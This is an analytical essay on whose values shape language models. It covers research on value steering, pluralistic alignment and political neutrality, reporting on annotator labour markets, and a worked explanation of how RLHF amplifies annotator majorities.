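Patients can ask for a different standard only if they know that the advice depends on one, have some idea of which standard the model applied, and can describe their own. A doctor might type "assume a 5% threshold", but a frightened patient probably won't. The option to change the default is therefore most useful to people who already understand the decision and need the advice least.

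Developers can reduce this problem by having the model state its assumption, for instance by adding, "I'm assuming you would rather make a needless trip than risk missing something serious," or by having it learn a user's preferences over time. Even so, somebody has to choose the initial assumption and decide which settings users can change. *Which Objectives Need a Dial?* (2026) tests ways of measuring which of a model's objectives conflict. These measurements can identify pairs of objectives that might deserve an adjustable setting, but the paper treats the choice of which settings to offer as a value judgement for the people affected to make.

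### How far models can be steered

The argument from capability also relies on the factual claim that a model can judge by any standard a user requests. Recent experiments suggest that models can apply some standards much better than others.

In *VALUEFLOW*, Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026) tested ten models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with 500 prompts and 32 values. They told each model to answer as a person who strongly valued, slightly valued, slightly rejected or strongly rejected something, such as benevolence or security. A judging model then ranked each answer against five texts that the researchers had already scored for how strongly they supported that value. The researchers used three such rankings to score the answer from −10 to 10, then compared that score with the score of the model's answer without the instruction.

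Grok 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 3 and GLM-4 changed their answers a lot, whether the researchers told them to express a value or reject it. Claude Sonnet 4 and Phi-4 changed theirs little, especially when told to reject a value. Even a strong instruction to reject benevolence left their answers close to the default. The effect also depended on the value. Instructions about conformity hardly changed the models' answers in either direction. Models readily expressed more hedonism when told to, but instructions to express less had a weaker effect.

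A small shift can have several causes. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) finds that a model has less room to express a value more strongly if its ordinary answers already express it strongly. Developers may also have trained some models not to argue against kindness. Such a model might be able to write the answer but be disposed not to. This would support the distinction between ability and disposition, but it would undermine the conclusion that the model favours no standard.

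The measurements are also noisy. When different models rated the same texts directly, they disagreed 48% of the time on whether a text supported or opposed a value. Ranking reduced this to 29%, which is still high. The ten models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may respond differently.

People hold several values at once, and models combined these poorly. Kim and colleagues asked models to express five values at once: one strongly positive, two slightly positive, one slightly negative and one strongly negative. The strongly positive value dominated the answers, and instructions to reject a value mostly weakened that value without reversing it. A patient who cares a great deal about safety but hates hospitals might therefore get advice that reflects only her concern for safety.

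The same researchers tested whether steering makes a model answer as a real group would. They built value profiles for 22 American demographic groups from 5% of the data in an opinion survey, then had three models predict each group's most common answers. The models were right 55.7% to 59.1% of the time with the profiles, compared with 51.2% to 56.8% when given only the group's name. The profiles helped, but the models still got about four answers in ten wrong.

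*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) reports that steering models works less well as the requested behaviour is specified more precisely. Its tests covered areas such as language and personality but not safety-critical uses, so they are only indirect evidence about a request for a particular medical threshold.

Part of the difficulty may come from the training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. *Steer Model beyond Assistant* (2026) describes this training as pulling models towards a "generic, educated, accommodating assistant", so that they struggle to speak as a young child or a typical survey respondent. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) measured the effect by comparing three open models before and after such training. They gave each version a task description and some examples, often one person's earlier answers, and had it predict the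 next answer.

The chatbot versions were significantly less accurate in 35 of 76 comparisons and significantly more accurate in 7. But on eight tests of general ability, the same training raised accuracy more often than it lowered it. So the training seems to have made it harder for the models to adapt to a particular person, without making them less capable overall.

The loss was sometimes small. When the models predicted individuals' answers to the World Values Survey, an international poll, the original versions were right 41.1% to 42.1% of the time and the chatbot versions 39.4% to 40.6%. The loss also seems avoidable. Sorensen and colleagues retrained the original models on tasks that required adapting to different people, and the retrained models usually matched or beat the originals. All three models were small by commercial standards, with 8 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable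 numbers a model learns), so larger ones may lose less.

### Three measurable substitutes for neutrality

Since no single answer can suit everyone, some researchers aim for pluralism instead of neutrality, which means taking account of differing values and treating them as legitimate. *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models* (Sorensen, 2025) sets out three forms of pluralism, which Sorensen and colleagues first proposed in 2024. Researchers can test a model for each of these forms, unlike neutrality in general.

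*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) illustrates them with a city deciding whether to expand its car-free streets. In the example, 50% of residents want a broad expansion, 30% want an expansion with exemptions and 20% want to keep the streets as they are.

- Overton pluralism means showing the range of reasonable answers. The model sets out all three positions in one reply, and a tester checks whether any is missing. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of policies that the public finds acceptable at a given time.
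- Steerable pluralism means adopting a standpoint on request. If a user asks the model to put people with limited mobility first, its advice should follow from that priority. The tester checks whether it does, since a changed answer could still misrepresent the standpoint.
- Distributional pluralism means matching how often people in some population give each answer. A model that has to pick one position, and that answers the question many times, should choose broad expansion about half the time. In symbols, P_M(y | x) ≈ P_H(y | x), where the left side is the model's probability of giving answer y to question x and the right side is the share of people who give it.

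Each test requires someone to make a value judgement first. For Overton pluralism, someone has to decide which answers are reasonable. Sorensen counts an answer as reasonable if some inconclusive evidence supports it or if a significant part of the population agrees with it, so a popular mistake could qualify. Sorensen also allows further limits for safety. For steerable pluralism, someone has to decide which standpoints users may request, and for distributional pluralism, whose opinions the model should match. Sorensen accepts that pluralism may never be completely neutral but thinks it can still be fairer than a single answer.

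The three forms can also conflict. A reply that lists all three positions on car-free streets doesn't match what any resident would choose, so a model that always gives it fails the distributional test. A model that passes by giving one position per reply shows each user a single view, and one user in five hears only that the city should change nothing. If the model follows each user's stated priorities, its answers will reflect its users, who may not be representative of the city's residents.

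The conflict is sharper in medical advice. Suppose 70% of doctors would send a particular chest-pain patient to hospital. A model that matched them would send seven in ten identical patients and tell the other three to stay at home, choosing between them at random. Matching a population makes sense for predicting a survey, but a patient has little reason to want it. Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) gave models clinical dilemmas in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*. The models discussed most of the values on both sides but nearly always recommended the same option for a given dilemma, so they did much better on the first form of pluralism than on the third.

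A product can combine the forms by showing the range of views first and adopting one when the user asks. Showing the range is then the default, and the developer still has to decide how much space to give a view that 20% of people hold. Giving every view equal space exaggerates the support for rare ones, while allocating space by popularity leaves less room to explain minority views.

Matching a population's totals can also hide serious errors. Wu and Bodhwani imagine two groups of equal size, where 80% of one and 20% of the other choose the same option. A model that swaps the two percentages is badly wrong about both groups but still matches the overall figure of 50%.

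Chatbot training has so far tended to make this kind of matching worse. Sorensen and colleagues measured the gap between models' answers and target distributions, most of them drawn from human responses, on seven datasets. The gap was larger after chatbot training in 20 of 21 comparisons. On a collection of international opinion questions, the gap roughly tripled for two of the three models. The chatbot versions concentrated on a few answers even where people were divided. This may suit a developer who wants one dependable answer, but that answer excludes many people's views.

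According to *Coordinates of Capability* (2026), Poole-Dayan and colleagues found that models covering more viewpoints tended to score somewhat lower on political neutrality. A bland, centrist reply may seem impartial because it leaves out positions that many people hold.

### Is neutrality impossible?

Fisher and colleagues argue that complete political neutrality is impossible, for people as well as machines. Someone who calls for neutrality gives special weight to tolerance and civility. The middle of the political spectrum is a political position too, and saying nothing helps whichever side is already stronger. Nobody can be sure of another person's intent, and the consequences of an answer are too uncertain to show that it was neutral in effect. Models also face technical obstacles. Their training data and annotators may lean one way, and because their output is partly random, even a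 model with no lean on average can give one user a slanted answer.

These arguments do not all support the same conclusion. The argument that silence helps the stronger side counts against neutrality of effect, but it doesn't show that a developer whose model stays silent about an election wants the front-runner to win. Outsiders can't confirm neutrality of aim because intent is hard to know, but that doesn't make it impossible. Fisher and colleagues also acknowledge that neutrality of justification may be possible for those who accept that it rests on values such as tolerance. Their case is therefore strongest against a developer who claims to be neutral in every sense, and weaker against one who specifies which sense it means and gives evidence for it.

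They still think neutrality is worth approximating, because it respects people's freedom to decide for themselves and because it is often hard to know which view is best. They propose eight techniques and compare them on usefulness, safety, clarity, fairness and user control, but none does well on all five.

| Technique | How it works | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model declines to answer | Usefulness, user's control |
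| Avoidance | The model gives related information without answering | Clarity, user's control |
| Reasonable pluralism | The model presents all reasonable views | Safety, clarity |
| Output transparency | The model labels a biased answer as biased | Safety, fairness |
| Uniform neutrality | The model answers consistently, whoever asks | User's control |
| Reflective neutrality | The model mirrors each user's own leaning | Safety, fairness |
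| System transparency | The developer discloses the model's leanings | Safety, fairness |
| Neutrality through diversity | Users choose among models with different leanings | Safety, clarity |

Some of these techniques conflict. Uniform neutrality gives a liberal and a conservative the same answer, while reflective neutrality gives each an answer that fits their politics. Each technique treats the two users equally in a different sense, and a developer has to decide which sense matters more. Fisher and colleagues note that even refusal can do harm, for example when it keeps members of a minority from learning their rights.

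They also chose what they considered the best response to each type of question, then tested which techniques four models used. On political opinion questions, they wanted the model to present several views. GPT-4o did so in 99.3% of its answers, while Llama 3.3 took a side in 8.1% and DeepSeek's R1 in 20.8%. These models are now old, and GPT-4o labelled all the answers, including its own. Two people checked 15 answers from each set of questions, with 75% agreement.

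Even deciding which questions call for balance requires a value judgement. Fisher and colleagues wrote 48 questions about human rights, based on the United Nations' declaration, and decided that the model should answer them directly. They considered Claude 3.5 Sonnet too cautious because it presented several views in 68.8% of cases and avoided the question in another 16.7%. Most readers may agree with them, but someone who rejects one of those rights would see a direct answer as taking sides.

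### Do users take the advice as objective?

The fourth premise of the criticism is that developers present the model's judgement as neutral or that users take it to be neutral. If users knew whose standard they were getting, they could discount it, as readers do with a newspaper whose politics they know.

Research from before the spread of chatbots gives this premise some support. In experiments that Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore published in 2019, people gave more weight to the same advice when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person. Noah Castelo, Maarten Bos and Donald Lehmann found in the same year that people trusted algorithms less for tasks that seemed subjective, and that presenting a task as objective increased their trust. A patient may therefore trust a chatbot's advice on chest pain partly because the question sounds purely medical, and overlook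 the weighing of risks in the answer. But people can also trust advice without thinking it free of values, as they do when they rely on a doctor they know to be cautious.

Users may also call a model neutral only because it agrees with them. Fisher and colleagues cite research showing that people prefer models that reinforce their own views, and they note that what looks neutral from one political or cultural perspective can look biased from another. For example, "go to hospital" may seem like plain medical fact to a cautious person but alarmist to someone who avoids doctors.

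Telling users about a model's leaning might not be enough to protect them. Fisher and colleagues report that politically biased models can influence people's decisions even when those people know about the bias. A warning label would make the developer more honest and weaken the complaint that particular values are being passed off as neutral. But it would not remove the influence of those values on users, so the developer would still owe them reasons for its choice of default.

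## Who the annotators and authors are, and whose judgement they give

The first premise of the criticism is that the people whose judgements shape a model are few and do not represent its users. Between 2020 and 2022, developers published enough about their annotators for outsiders to check this premise for the early chatbots. They have published much less since, although journalists have learned a lot about the companies that now recruit professionals for the work.

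### The annotators of 2020 to 2022

To train InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and Scale AI, a company that sells training data. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced the model, includes survey results from 19 of these annotators. González Barman and colleagues report that 52.6% of respondents were Southeast Asian and 31.6% White, which would be ten and six people. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) says that Filipino and Bangladeshi nationals made up half of OpenAI's annotators.

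Most of InstructGPT's annotators were probably not American, but the model did not necessarily learn Filipino or Bangladeshi values from them. OpenAI's researchers, who were aligning the model to their own preferences, wrote the instructions and answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. An annotator in Manila who did the job well therefore marked answers as the researchers would have.

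*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) describes an earlier OpenAI project that trained a model to summarise texts. The 21 annotators who answered the project's survey had varied backgrounds but were more likely to be White and American. The paper argues that where people might disagree about how a model should behave, the annotators should include members of the groups the model will affect.

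Anthropic's main group in 2022 was even smaller. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes about 30 "select" workers who regularly received the most important tasks. Roughly half came from Upwork and half from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The Mechanical Turk workers, about 15 people, usually produced 80–85% of the group's weekly comparisons. According to the summary in *Decoding Alignment* (2025), all of Anthropic's workers were based in the United States, 68% were White, about 80% were 45 or younger, and more than 70% had an undergraduate or master's degree.

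Anthropic also recruited 324 Americans as a red team, people who try to provoke a model into harmful answers so that its developer can correct them. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) reports that 79% of the team were White, compared with 75.8% of the population in the census. This is a fairly close match, but it covers only one characteristic and one country.

*LaMDA* (2022), a paper on an early Google chatbot, acknowledges the same limitation. It reports that 116 people labelled answers for safety, and warns that Google's crowdworkers may not reflect its users, partly because people aged 25 to 34 were over-represented.

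The premise holds for these early models. A few dozen to a few hundred people did the work, and the developers did not claim that these workers represented the users.

### The market for professional judgement

Many people now work as annotators. Josh Dzieza's *You Could Be Next* (2026), an investigation for The Verge and New York Magazine, draws on interviews with more than 30 workers. It reports Mercor's claim that around 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week, and Scale AI's claim to have more than 700,000 graduates. Surge AI advertises Supreme Court litigators and management consultants.

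Dzieza traces the growth of this market to a weakness in earlier training. Models trained on people's grades became very good at sounding clever but remained unreliable. Programming was an exception, because a computer can run code to check whether it works. No such test exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement, so developers began paying professionals to write rubrics, which are detailed criteria for good work. Gold reports an estimate that the industry is worth at least $17 billion, and says Mercor's experts reach agreement on their rubrics with others in the same field.

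Pay varies widely. Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, a Swedish report on what doctors and lawyers earn from this work, gives Mercor's advertised rates as $110 to $250 an hour for doctors and $60 to $150 for lawyers. Mercor's compilation of salary data puts the average for all AI trainers at $31. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* relays a Bloomberg report that recruiters offer civil rights attorneys up to $400. Dagens PS also cites workers who describe earning as little as €3 an hour labelling data, although a recruiter had advertised €26 or more.

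Some of these professionals still practise. El Cronista's *La última jugada del megamillonario más “escuchado” por Milei* profiles Tasha Kozak, a school social worker in Florida who logs on to Mercor after her day's work. She earns as much from twenty hours a week there as from forty hours of helping families. Others join because they have lost work in their own professions. Dzieza describes an illustrator who joined Mercor after 85% of her work disappeared, and a television writer whose producers had started drafting episodes with ChatGPT. A pool recruited this way probably has a larger share of people who need money quickly and can work at short notice than their professions as a whole.

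Software usually makes the first selection. Applicants to Mercor talk on camera to an AI interviewer that asks about their experience. According to Bianet's *Humans in the machine*, such interviewers also assess speech, including pace and pronunciation, to measure how logically a candidate thinks. Fluent speech is poor evidence that someone grades medical advice well, and such a test could put non-native speakers at a disadvantage. Mercor says it accepts 1% to 2% of applicants, but Bianet quotes no evidence on which applicants the software tends to select.

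### What the annotators know about their work

Annotators often don't know whose model they are training or why. Dzieza follows Katya (a pseudonym), a former journalist who joined a Mercor project with hundreds of others. They wrote example user requests, ideal answers and the criteria that defined those answers. Her managers called the customer only "the client" and did not explain the project's purpose. Projects have code names, and workers who discover the client's identity are forbidden to tell even their colleagues. One Mercor agreement allows them to say only that they provide expertise in some field "to improve models for a top AI lab".

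Secrecy about what a model will be used for can affect an expert's judgement. A doctor would reasonably grade an answer about chest pain differently for a service that advises the public than for a tool that emergency physicians use. If she doesn't know which she is training, she has to guess who will read the answer, and two doctors with the same views may guess differently.

The companies also divide the work among many people. Kozak's team of 40 writes social-work tasks for a model from fictional cases. A second team reviews the model's responses, and a third fills in further information about the training. On other projects that Dzieza describes, some people write rubrics, others grade the rubrics, and others use them to grade answers. A social worker may therefore never see the answer that her criteria produce, and no single person makes the final judgement.

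Time pressure may lower the quality of that judgement. Mercor tracks some workers' time with monitoring software, and several workers told Dzieza that managers threatened to remove people who worked too slowly. A retail expert had to write requests that a model would fail. Her target time fell from eight hours to five and then to three and a half. She then switched off the monitoring and asked chatbots to help her write the requests. The data companies forbid using chatbots this way because they are selling human expertise. Bianet's interviewee, a communications specialist, describes rubrics that kept changing and team leaders who rarely answered questions about them.

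These accounts come from workers who agreed to speak to journalists, and people with complaints may have been more willing to do so. Some also enjoyed the work. Katya said her first project was "like having a real job", and a playwright was earning $10,000 a month. Mercor's spokesperson told Dzieza that this is contract work, which can pause or end at any time, and that many complaints came from people expecting a full-time job. Workers have filed class actions against Mercor and Surge for treating them as independent contractors, and Bianet reports that Scale AI agreed to a $12.5 million settlement in April 2026.

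The conditions matter because a larger pool of annotators does not automatically contribute more independent judgement. Annotators who fear removal have a reason to write what they think the client wants. If 30,000 people do this, the result could be closer to the client's judgement than to their own.

### The authors of texts and constitutions

Far more people contribute as document authors, mostly without knowing it. Anyone who has written a public web page may have helped to train a model. But a quality filter gives some writers much more influence than others. In 2022, Suchin Gururangan and colleagues tested their reconstruction of GPT-3's filter on articles from American high-school newspapers. The filter was more likely to rate an article as high quality if the school was large and in a wealthy, educated, urban area. The ratings also did not correspond well to other measures of quality,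 such as whether a text was factual.

Newer filters use other criteria and may favour different writers. But when a filter rejects a student's article, no one has argued with her about its quality, and she has no way of finding out that it was rejected.

At the other extreme, a few people write constitutions and model specifications, and they know exactly what they are writing for. Anthropic credits one employee, the philosopher Amanda Askell, as the primary author of the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, though others contributed. Coyne observes that a constitution's principles are usually specific enough to contain some of the designers' preferences. An instruction to annotators to "avoid harmfulness" is so vague that it contains hardly any. An author's judgement can therefore affect far more answers through one sentence in a constitution than an annotator's does through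 one comparison.

### What developers do not disclose

Developers now say less about their annotators than they did in 2022. *Decoding Alignment* reports that, for Claude 3, Anthropic said it works with several data-work platforms, which engage and manage the workers. Anthropic also listed the workers' tasks, such as choosing preferred answers, grading answers against criteria and trying to provoke unsafe ones. It published a similar statement for Claude 4. Neither statement, as the survey quotes or describes it, gives the workers' number, countries, qualifications or pay. OpenAI discloses more about its network of physicians, but they are only part of its workforce.

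The data companies publish totals for their whole networks, which do not show who trained any particular model. Scale AI reports 700,000 graduates, but that total doesn't show how many are cardiologists or whether a given developer hired any of them. Confidentiality agreements prevent the workers from disclosing this themselves. Developers have therefore given the public little reason to think the annotators of current models are representative, though critics can't show that they aren't.

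### Three roles for an annotator

Whether a pool of annotators is too narrow depends on what they are there to do, so even a full list of their names would not settle the question. Coyne distinguishes three roles, which he calls extension, evidence and authority.

In the extension role, annotators apply the designers' judgement to cases that the designers don't have time to consider. They should answer as the designers would, and the designers have no reason to defer to an annotator they disagree with. InstructGPT's annotators mostly had this role.

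Annotators who give evidence tell the designers something they might not otherwise know. This may be a fact, such as whether a dose is toxic, or a community's opinion, such as whether most people would find a joke offensive. The designers would be irrational to ignore such an annotator simply because they disagreed with her.

Annotators with authority help decide how the model should behave, and their decision binds the designers to some degree, even if the designers think it mistaken. Coyne compares such a group to a "mini-legislature". Its members get their authority from being a random or representative sample of the people concerned and from the designers' agreement to let them decide, so they do not need to know more than anyone else.

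Each role needs a different annotation pipeline. The table splits the evidence role in two because asking about facts requires different methods from asking about a community's views.

| Role | Whom to choose | A suitable question | How to check the answers | How to combine them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers would | Which answer best fits company policy? | Compare them with the designers' own answers or with each other | Majority verdict |
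| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Given what you know, is this true? | Measure agreement between annotators | Usually a majority verdict |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Would most people find this offensive? | Do not penalise disagreement | Record the share on each side |
| Authority | A random, representative sample | Should the system be able to say this? | Do not penalise disagreement | Whatever rule is fair, perhaps majority vote |

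The distinction affects how a developer should treat disagreement between annotators. If ten pharmacologists disagree about whether a dose is lethal, some of them are wrong, and the developer should find out why. If ten members of the public disagree about whether a joke is offensive, the disagreement may be what the developer needs to know. Removing the dissenters would improve the data on the dose, but it would make the data on the joke misleading by hiding how much people's views differ.

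Coyne considers the objection that annotators can't have real authority because they work for the developer. He replies that governments set up independent agencies and leave them to make their own decisions, and a developer could do the same. This is possible in principle, but the market Dzieza describes doesn't work that way. An annotator who doesn't know the client, can't discuss the project and may lose her access overnight can't bind the client to anything.

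### When a pipeline mixes the roles

A developer that wants annotators to represent the public can't also select them for agreeing with its staff. Coyne calls the combination of authority and extension "flatly inconsistent", because annotators' authority depends on their independence, and every step that brings them into line with the designers takes away that independence.

Extension and evidence usually conflict too, since an annotator can't always report both what the designers think and what is true. But they don't conflict when the designers want the model to get medical facts right, because an annotator then serves them best by ignoring their medical opinions and relying on her own knowledge.

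Evidence and authority are easier to combine. Coyne cites the philosopher David Estlund's comparison with juries. People have reason to accept a jury's verdict partly because juries tend to find the truth and partly because the court chooses jurors at random from the public.

Real pipelines have mixed the roles in less defensible ways. Anthropic's researchers in 2022 wanted their annotators' independent views of what was helpful and harmless, but they also discussed hard cases with them on the messaging service Slack, which may have passed the researchers' views on to the annotators. Coyne accepts that these discussions may have been necessary to run the project. OpenAI told InstructGPT's annotators to make sure that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" without saying by whose standard. One annotator could apply company policy, another her own conscience and a third her neighbours'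 views. Coyne suggests that such vague instructions partly explain why agreement among annotators is often low.

The professional market seems open to the same criticism. Mercor recruits doctors for what they know, which suits the evidence role. But when a client changes the rubric midway and Mercor drops people who don't keep up, the doctors also have to work out what the client wants. If the developer then advertises the result as the doctors' judgement, the doctors may appear to share responsibility for choices the developer made.

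### Jury learning

Jury learning, which Mitchell Gordon and colleagues proposed in 2022, is one way to keep disagreement in the data. Ordinary training combines the annotators' verdicts before the model learns from them, whereas jury learning models each annotator separately. The person using the system then chooses which people or groups should decide a case, and in what proportions. Coyne treats jury learning as an example of the authority role.

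Suppose a website wants to detect insulting comments about disabled people. In an ordinary dataset, non-disabled annotators may outnumber disabled ones and outvote them on what counts as an insult. With jury learning, the website could give disabled annotators half or all of the jury's seats, and the system would predict how that jury would rule.

This makes the choice of judges visible, and Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that no classifier can make every user happy. But the website still chooses the jury, and it can draw only on people in the dataset, so a group that no annotator belongs to can't be represented. The jurors also never consider the comment, because the system predicts their verdicts from what they said about other comments. They have less authority than a real jury, whose members can hear the case and change their minds.

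### Which role suits which question

Coyne recommends dividing annotation into separate questions and choosing a role for each based mainly on what would make an answer correct.

For factual accuracy, such as whether a medication dose is right, he recommends evidence from people who know the subject. Designers don't know more about doses than a pharmacologist does. For offensiveness, he recommends evidence about the community's views, because he thinks those views are the only standard. For style, such as whether a model should sound excited or neutral, he recommends extension, perhaps with some evidence about what customers like. The company owns the product and has an interest in how it sounds, and nobody else has much of a moral claim to decide.

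Coyne recommends authority for political controversy. His example is whether a model should say who won the 2020 American presidential election or refuse to answer. He accepts that the election had an objective winner, but he thinks the decision to answer or refuse affects the public and needs democratic input. This is the least convincing of his examples, because a representative group might vote for refusal, and a model that obeyed would withhold a well-documented fact from people who asked for it. The case for authority seems stronger when the facts leave the question open, for instance whether a model should argue for a higher minimum wage.

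Where reasonable people persistently disagree and no independent standard exists, he does not think the nature of the question settles the choice between extension and authority, and he allows either. Extension clearly leaves responsibility with the developer, but it gives the decision to what he calls "an arbitrary few", who may decide what is good for everybody else. Authority spreads the decision more fairly but makes it harder to say who should answer for a bad one.

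Coyne's proposal would cost more than a single pipeline, and someone would still have to decide how much each quality should count when an answer is accurate but offensive. He replies that any method that produces a single reward already involves this decision implicitly, and that developers can ask which of the three roles should settle it. That is reasonable, but it means that combining the results of the separate questions still requires a value judgement.

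### A doctor grades a reply about end-of-life care

Suppose a woman writes that her father has advanced lung disease and is struggling to breathe, and asks whether he should go on a ventilator. One reply says that a ventilator might keep him alive for a few weeks, but he would probably not leave intensive care, and it would be kinder to let him go. Another gives the same outlook, describes both treatment and comfort care, and asks what her father has said he wants. A hospital doctor grading the two replies prefers the first.

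She is well placed to judge the outlook. She should know whether a few weeks is a realistic estimate, and a developer could check her view against those of other specialists or the records of similar patients. Her preferences about dying don't matter here, because she is giving evidence about a fact.

She also has some idea of how families will take the phrase "let him go", because she has spoken to many of them, but here she is reporting other people's feelings. Families who never come to her hospital, perhaps because they are poor or because their religion leads them to refuse its care, may differ from those she meets. A developer that wants to know how the phrase sounds should ask a wide range of patients and relatives, and record how many find it comforting and how many cruel. The choice between a formal and a warm reply is largely a matter of style, so she can follow the developer's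 guidelines on that.

Calling comfort care "kinder" recommends it over a few more weeks of life, and no medical fact makes that recommendation correct for everyone. Some people would accept almost any treatment to see a grandchild born. The doctor's training gives her no special standing to decide this for the model's users. Under Coyne's scheme, the developer could openly make the choice as its own or leave it to a representative group.

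Neither option quite fits, because the father has a stronger claim than either of them. If 70% of a representative sample preferred comfort care, that would not be a reason for him to prefer it. A representative group could reasonably decide what the model should do before it has information about the patient's wishes, for example that it should always ask. In a case this personal, the group should set only that default and leave the treatment to the patient.

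If the doctor gives only a single mark, none of this appears in the data. InstructGPT's annotators gave each answer an overall quality score from 1 to 7, along with some separate labels. A 6 for the first reply could mean that its prognosis is accurate, that its tone is gentle or that the doctor would choose comfort care for her own father. A reward model trained on many such marks could learn to score replies higher for recommending comfort care when most of the doctors only meant to reward an accurate prognosis. Separate marks would reduce this risk but not remove it, because a doctor who strongly favours comfort care might also consider a bleak prognosis more accurate than it is.

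### When a narrow pool is a fault

Coyne thinks that complaints about an unrepresentative pool are misplaced for extension, because annotators who are supposed to judge as the designers would will naturally resemble them. But the complaint then applies to the designers. A user who objects to OpenAI's researchers deciding how cautious medical advice should be has the same reason to object even if the annotators copied them accurately.

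When annotators give evidence about facts, their number and independence matter more than whether they represent the public. Condorcet's jury theorem, from the eighteenth century, explains why numbers help. If seven doctors each have a 70% chance of judging a reply correctly, and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right about 87% of the time. But if a misleading case lowers each doctor's chance to 40%, the majority will be right only about 29% of the time, and adding doctors will lower that figure further.

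Independence is just as important, because seven doctors who learned the same mistaken rule from the same textbook are little better than one. Even for a factual question, a pool of cardiologists from a single country can be too narrow if they share a blind spot. Coyne adds that annotators with different lives may notice different harms. A doctor who has never had to pay for an ambulance might not think to mark down a reply that ignores the cost. To catch such harms, a developer needs variety rather than proportional representation, since a few annotators from a small minority might be enough to point out a harm that everyone else has missed.

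When annotators give evidence about a community's views, drawing them from too narrow a group is an ordinary sampling error. About 15 Americans on Mechanical Turk can't tell a developer what Indonesians find offensive, however honest and careful they are. Hiring another thousand Americans would make the estimate of American views more precise but wouldn't correct the error.

A narrow pool damages the annotators' authority most, because they can claim authority only by representing the people concerned. None of the pools that developers documented between 2020 and 2022 would qualify as representative. A network of highly paid experts wouldn't either, because a company that admits 1% or 2% of applicants for their expertise is not choosing a cross-section of the public.

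The same reasoning applies to constitutions. A handful of employees can properly write one if the developer presents it as the company's own view, though users may still object that the company has too much influence. If the developer claims instead that it expresses what the public wants, the developer needs evidence from a representative group, such as the outside body in Collective Constitutional AI. The group would also have to represent the model's users, so a sample of Americans would have no special authority over what the model tells a patient in Malaysia.

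## How far the judgement survives training

The third premise of the criticism is that the annotators' judgement reaches the finished model. The make-up of the annotator pool matters to users only if this is true. Training could weaken a judgement, because the developer combines thousands of verdicts and then uses them to adjust a language model that has already learned from far more text. Training can also make a judgement stronger than it was among the annotators, for reasons that can be explained mathematically.

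### How a 60/40 split becomes 98/2

Suppose 100 annotators compare two answers to the chest-pain patient. Answer A sends her to hospital, and answer B suggests seeing a doctor tomorrow. Sixty annotators prefer A and forty prefer B. To turn such splits into scores, developers often use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, sets out for language models:

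P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / [exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)]

Here r_A and r_B are the rewards that the reward model gives the two answers. Training adjusts the rewards until the formula makes the annotators' choices as probable as possible. The formula depends only on the difference between the rewards, so adding ten to both changes nothing. If A has a probability of 0.6, its odds are 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, so r_A must exceed r_B by ln(1.5), or about 0.405.

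The developer then trains the language model to earn high rewards. To stop it drifting into strange text that happens to score well, the developer usually subtracts a penalty for moving away from the base model, meaning the model as it stood before this stage. Training then maximises

average reward − λ × D(π, π_base)

where π and π_base are the new and old models' probabilities, D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the first has moved from the second, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the exact solution, writing β for 1/λ:

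π(y | x) = π_base(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/λ) / Z(x)

The new probability of answer y to message x is the old probability multiplied by a factor that grows with the reward. Z(x) only makes the probabilities add up to one.

If the base model was equally likely to give either answer and λ is 1, the trained model gives A 60% of the time, matching the annotators' 60/40 split. If λ is 0.1, the difference in reward counts ten times as much. The odds of A rise from 1.5 to 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, so the model gives A about 98% of the time. Only about 2% of patients would receive B, though 40% of annotators preferred it. With a 90/10 split and the same λ, B would appear about once in 3.5 billion replies, so a patient could hardly tell from the replies which way of splitting, 60/40 or 90/10, had produced them.

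The result also depends on the base model's habits. Suppose it recommended hospital only 10% of the time. With λ at 1, the annotators' 60% majority raises that to 14%, while with λ at 0.1 it reaches about 86%. The developer's choice of λ can therefore determine whether the model's answers mostly follow the annotators or the earlier texts. The same arithmetic holds for direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that skips the separate reward model and treats the change in an answer's probability as its reward.

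Real training differs from this calculation in several ways. The reward model has usually not been trained on the patient's message or either answer, so it must generalise from other comparisons, and training may stop well short of the exact solution. The language model also chooses among countless wordings instead of two. Bradley–Terry gives each answer a single reward for everybody, so it can't distinguish sixty people who are sure of A and forty who are sure of B from a hundred people who each lean slightly towards A. If the developer records only the winner, the forty votes for B are lost before λ has any effect. Every recorded vote then favours A, and the formula's fit keeps improving as the gap between the two rewards grows, without limit.

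### Models tuned on different people's ratings

The most direct test is to train the same model on different people's ratings and compare the results. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did this in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, using ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. The participants rated answers to gender-related prompts for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did.

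The researchers then used DPO to tune seven open models on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups. Models tuned on women's ratings produced less toxic answers than models tuned on men's, by an average of 0.035 on the study's score. Tuning on liberals' ratings raised emotional awareness by 0.049 compared with conservatives' ratings, and tuning on White participants' ratings raised it by 0.046 compared with Black participants'. The effects were limited to the quality that people had rated. For example, tuning on women's toxicity ratings did not noticeably change emotional awareness.

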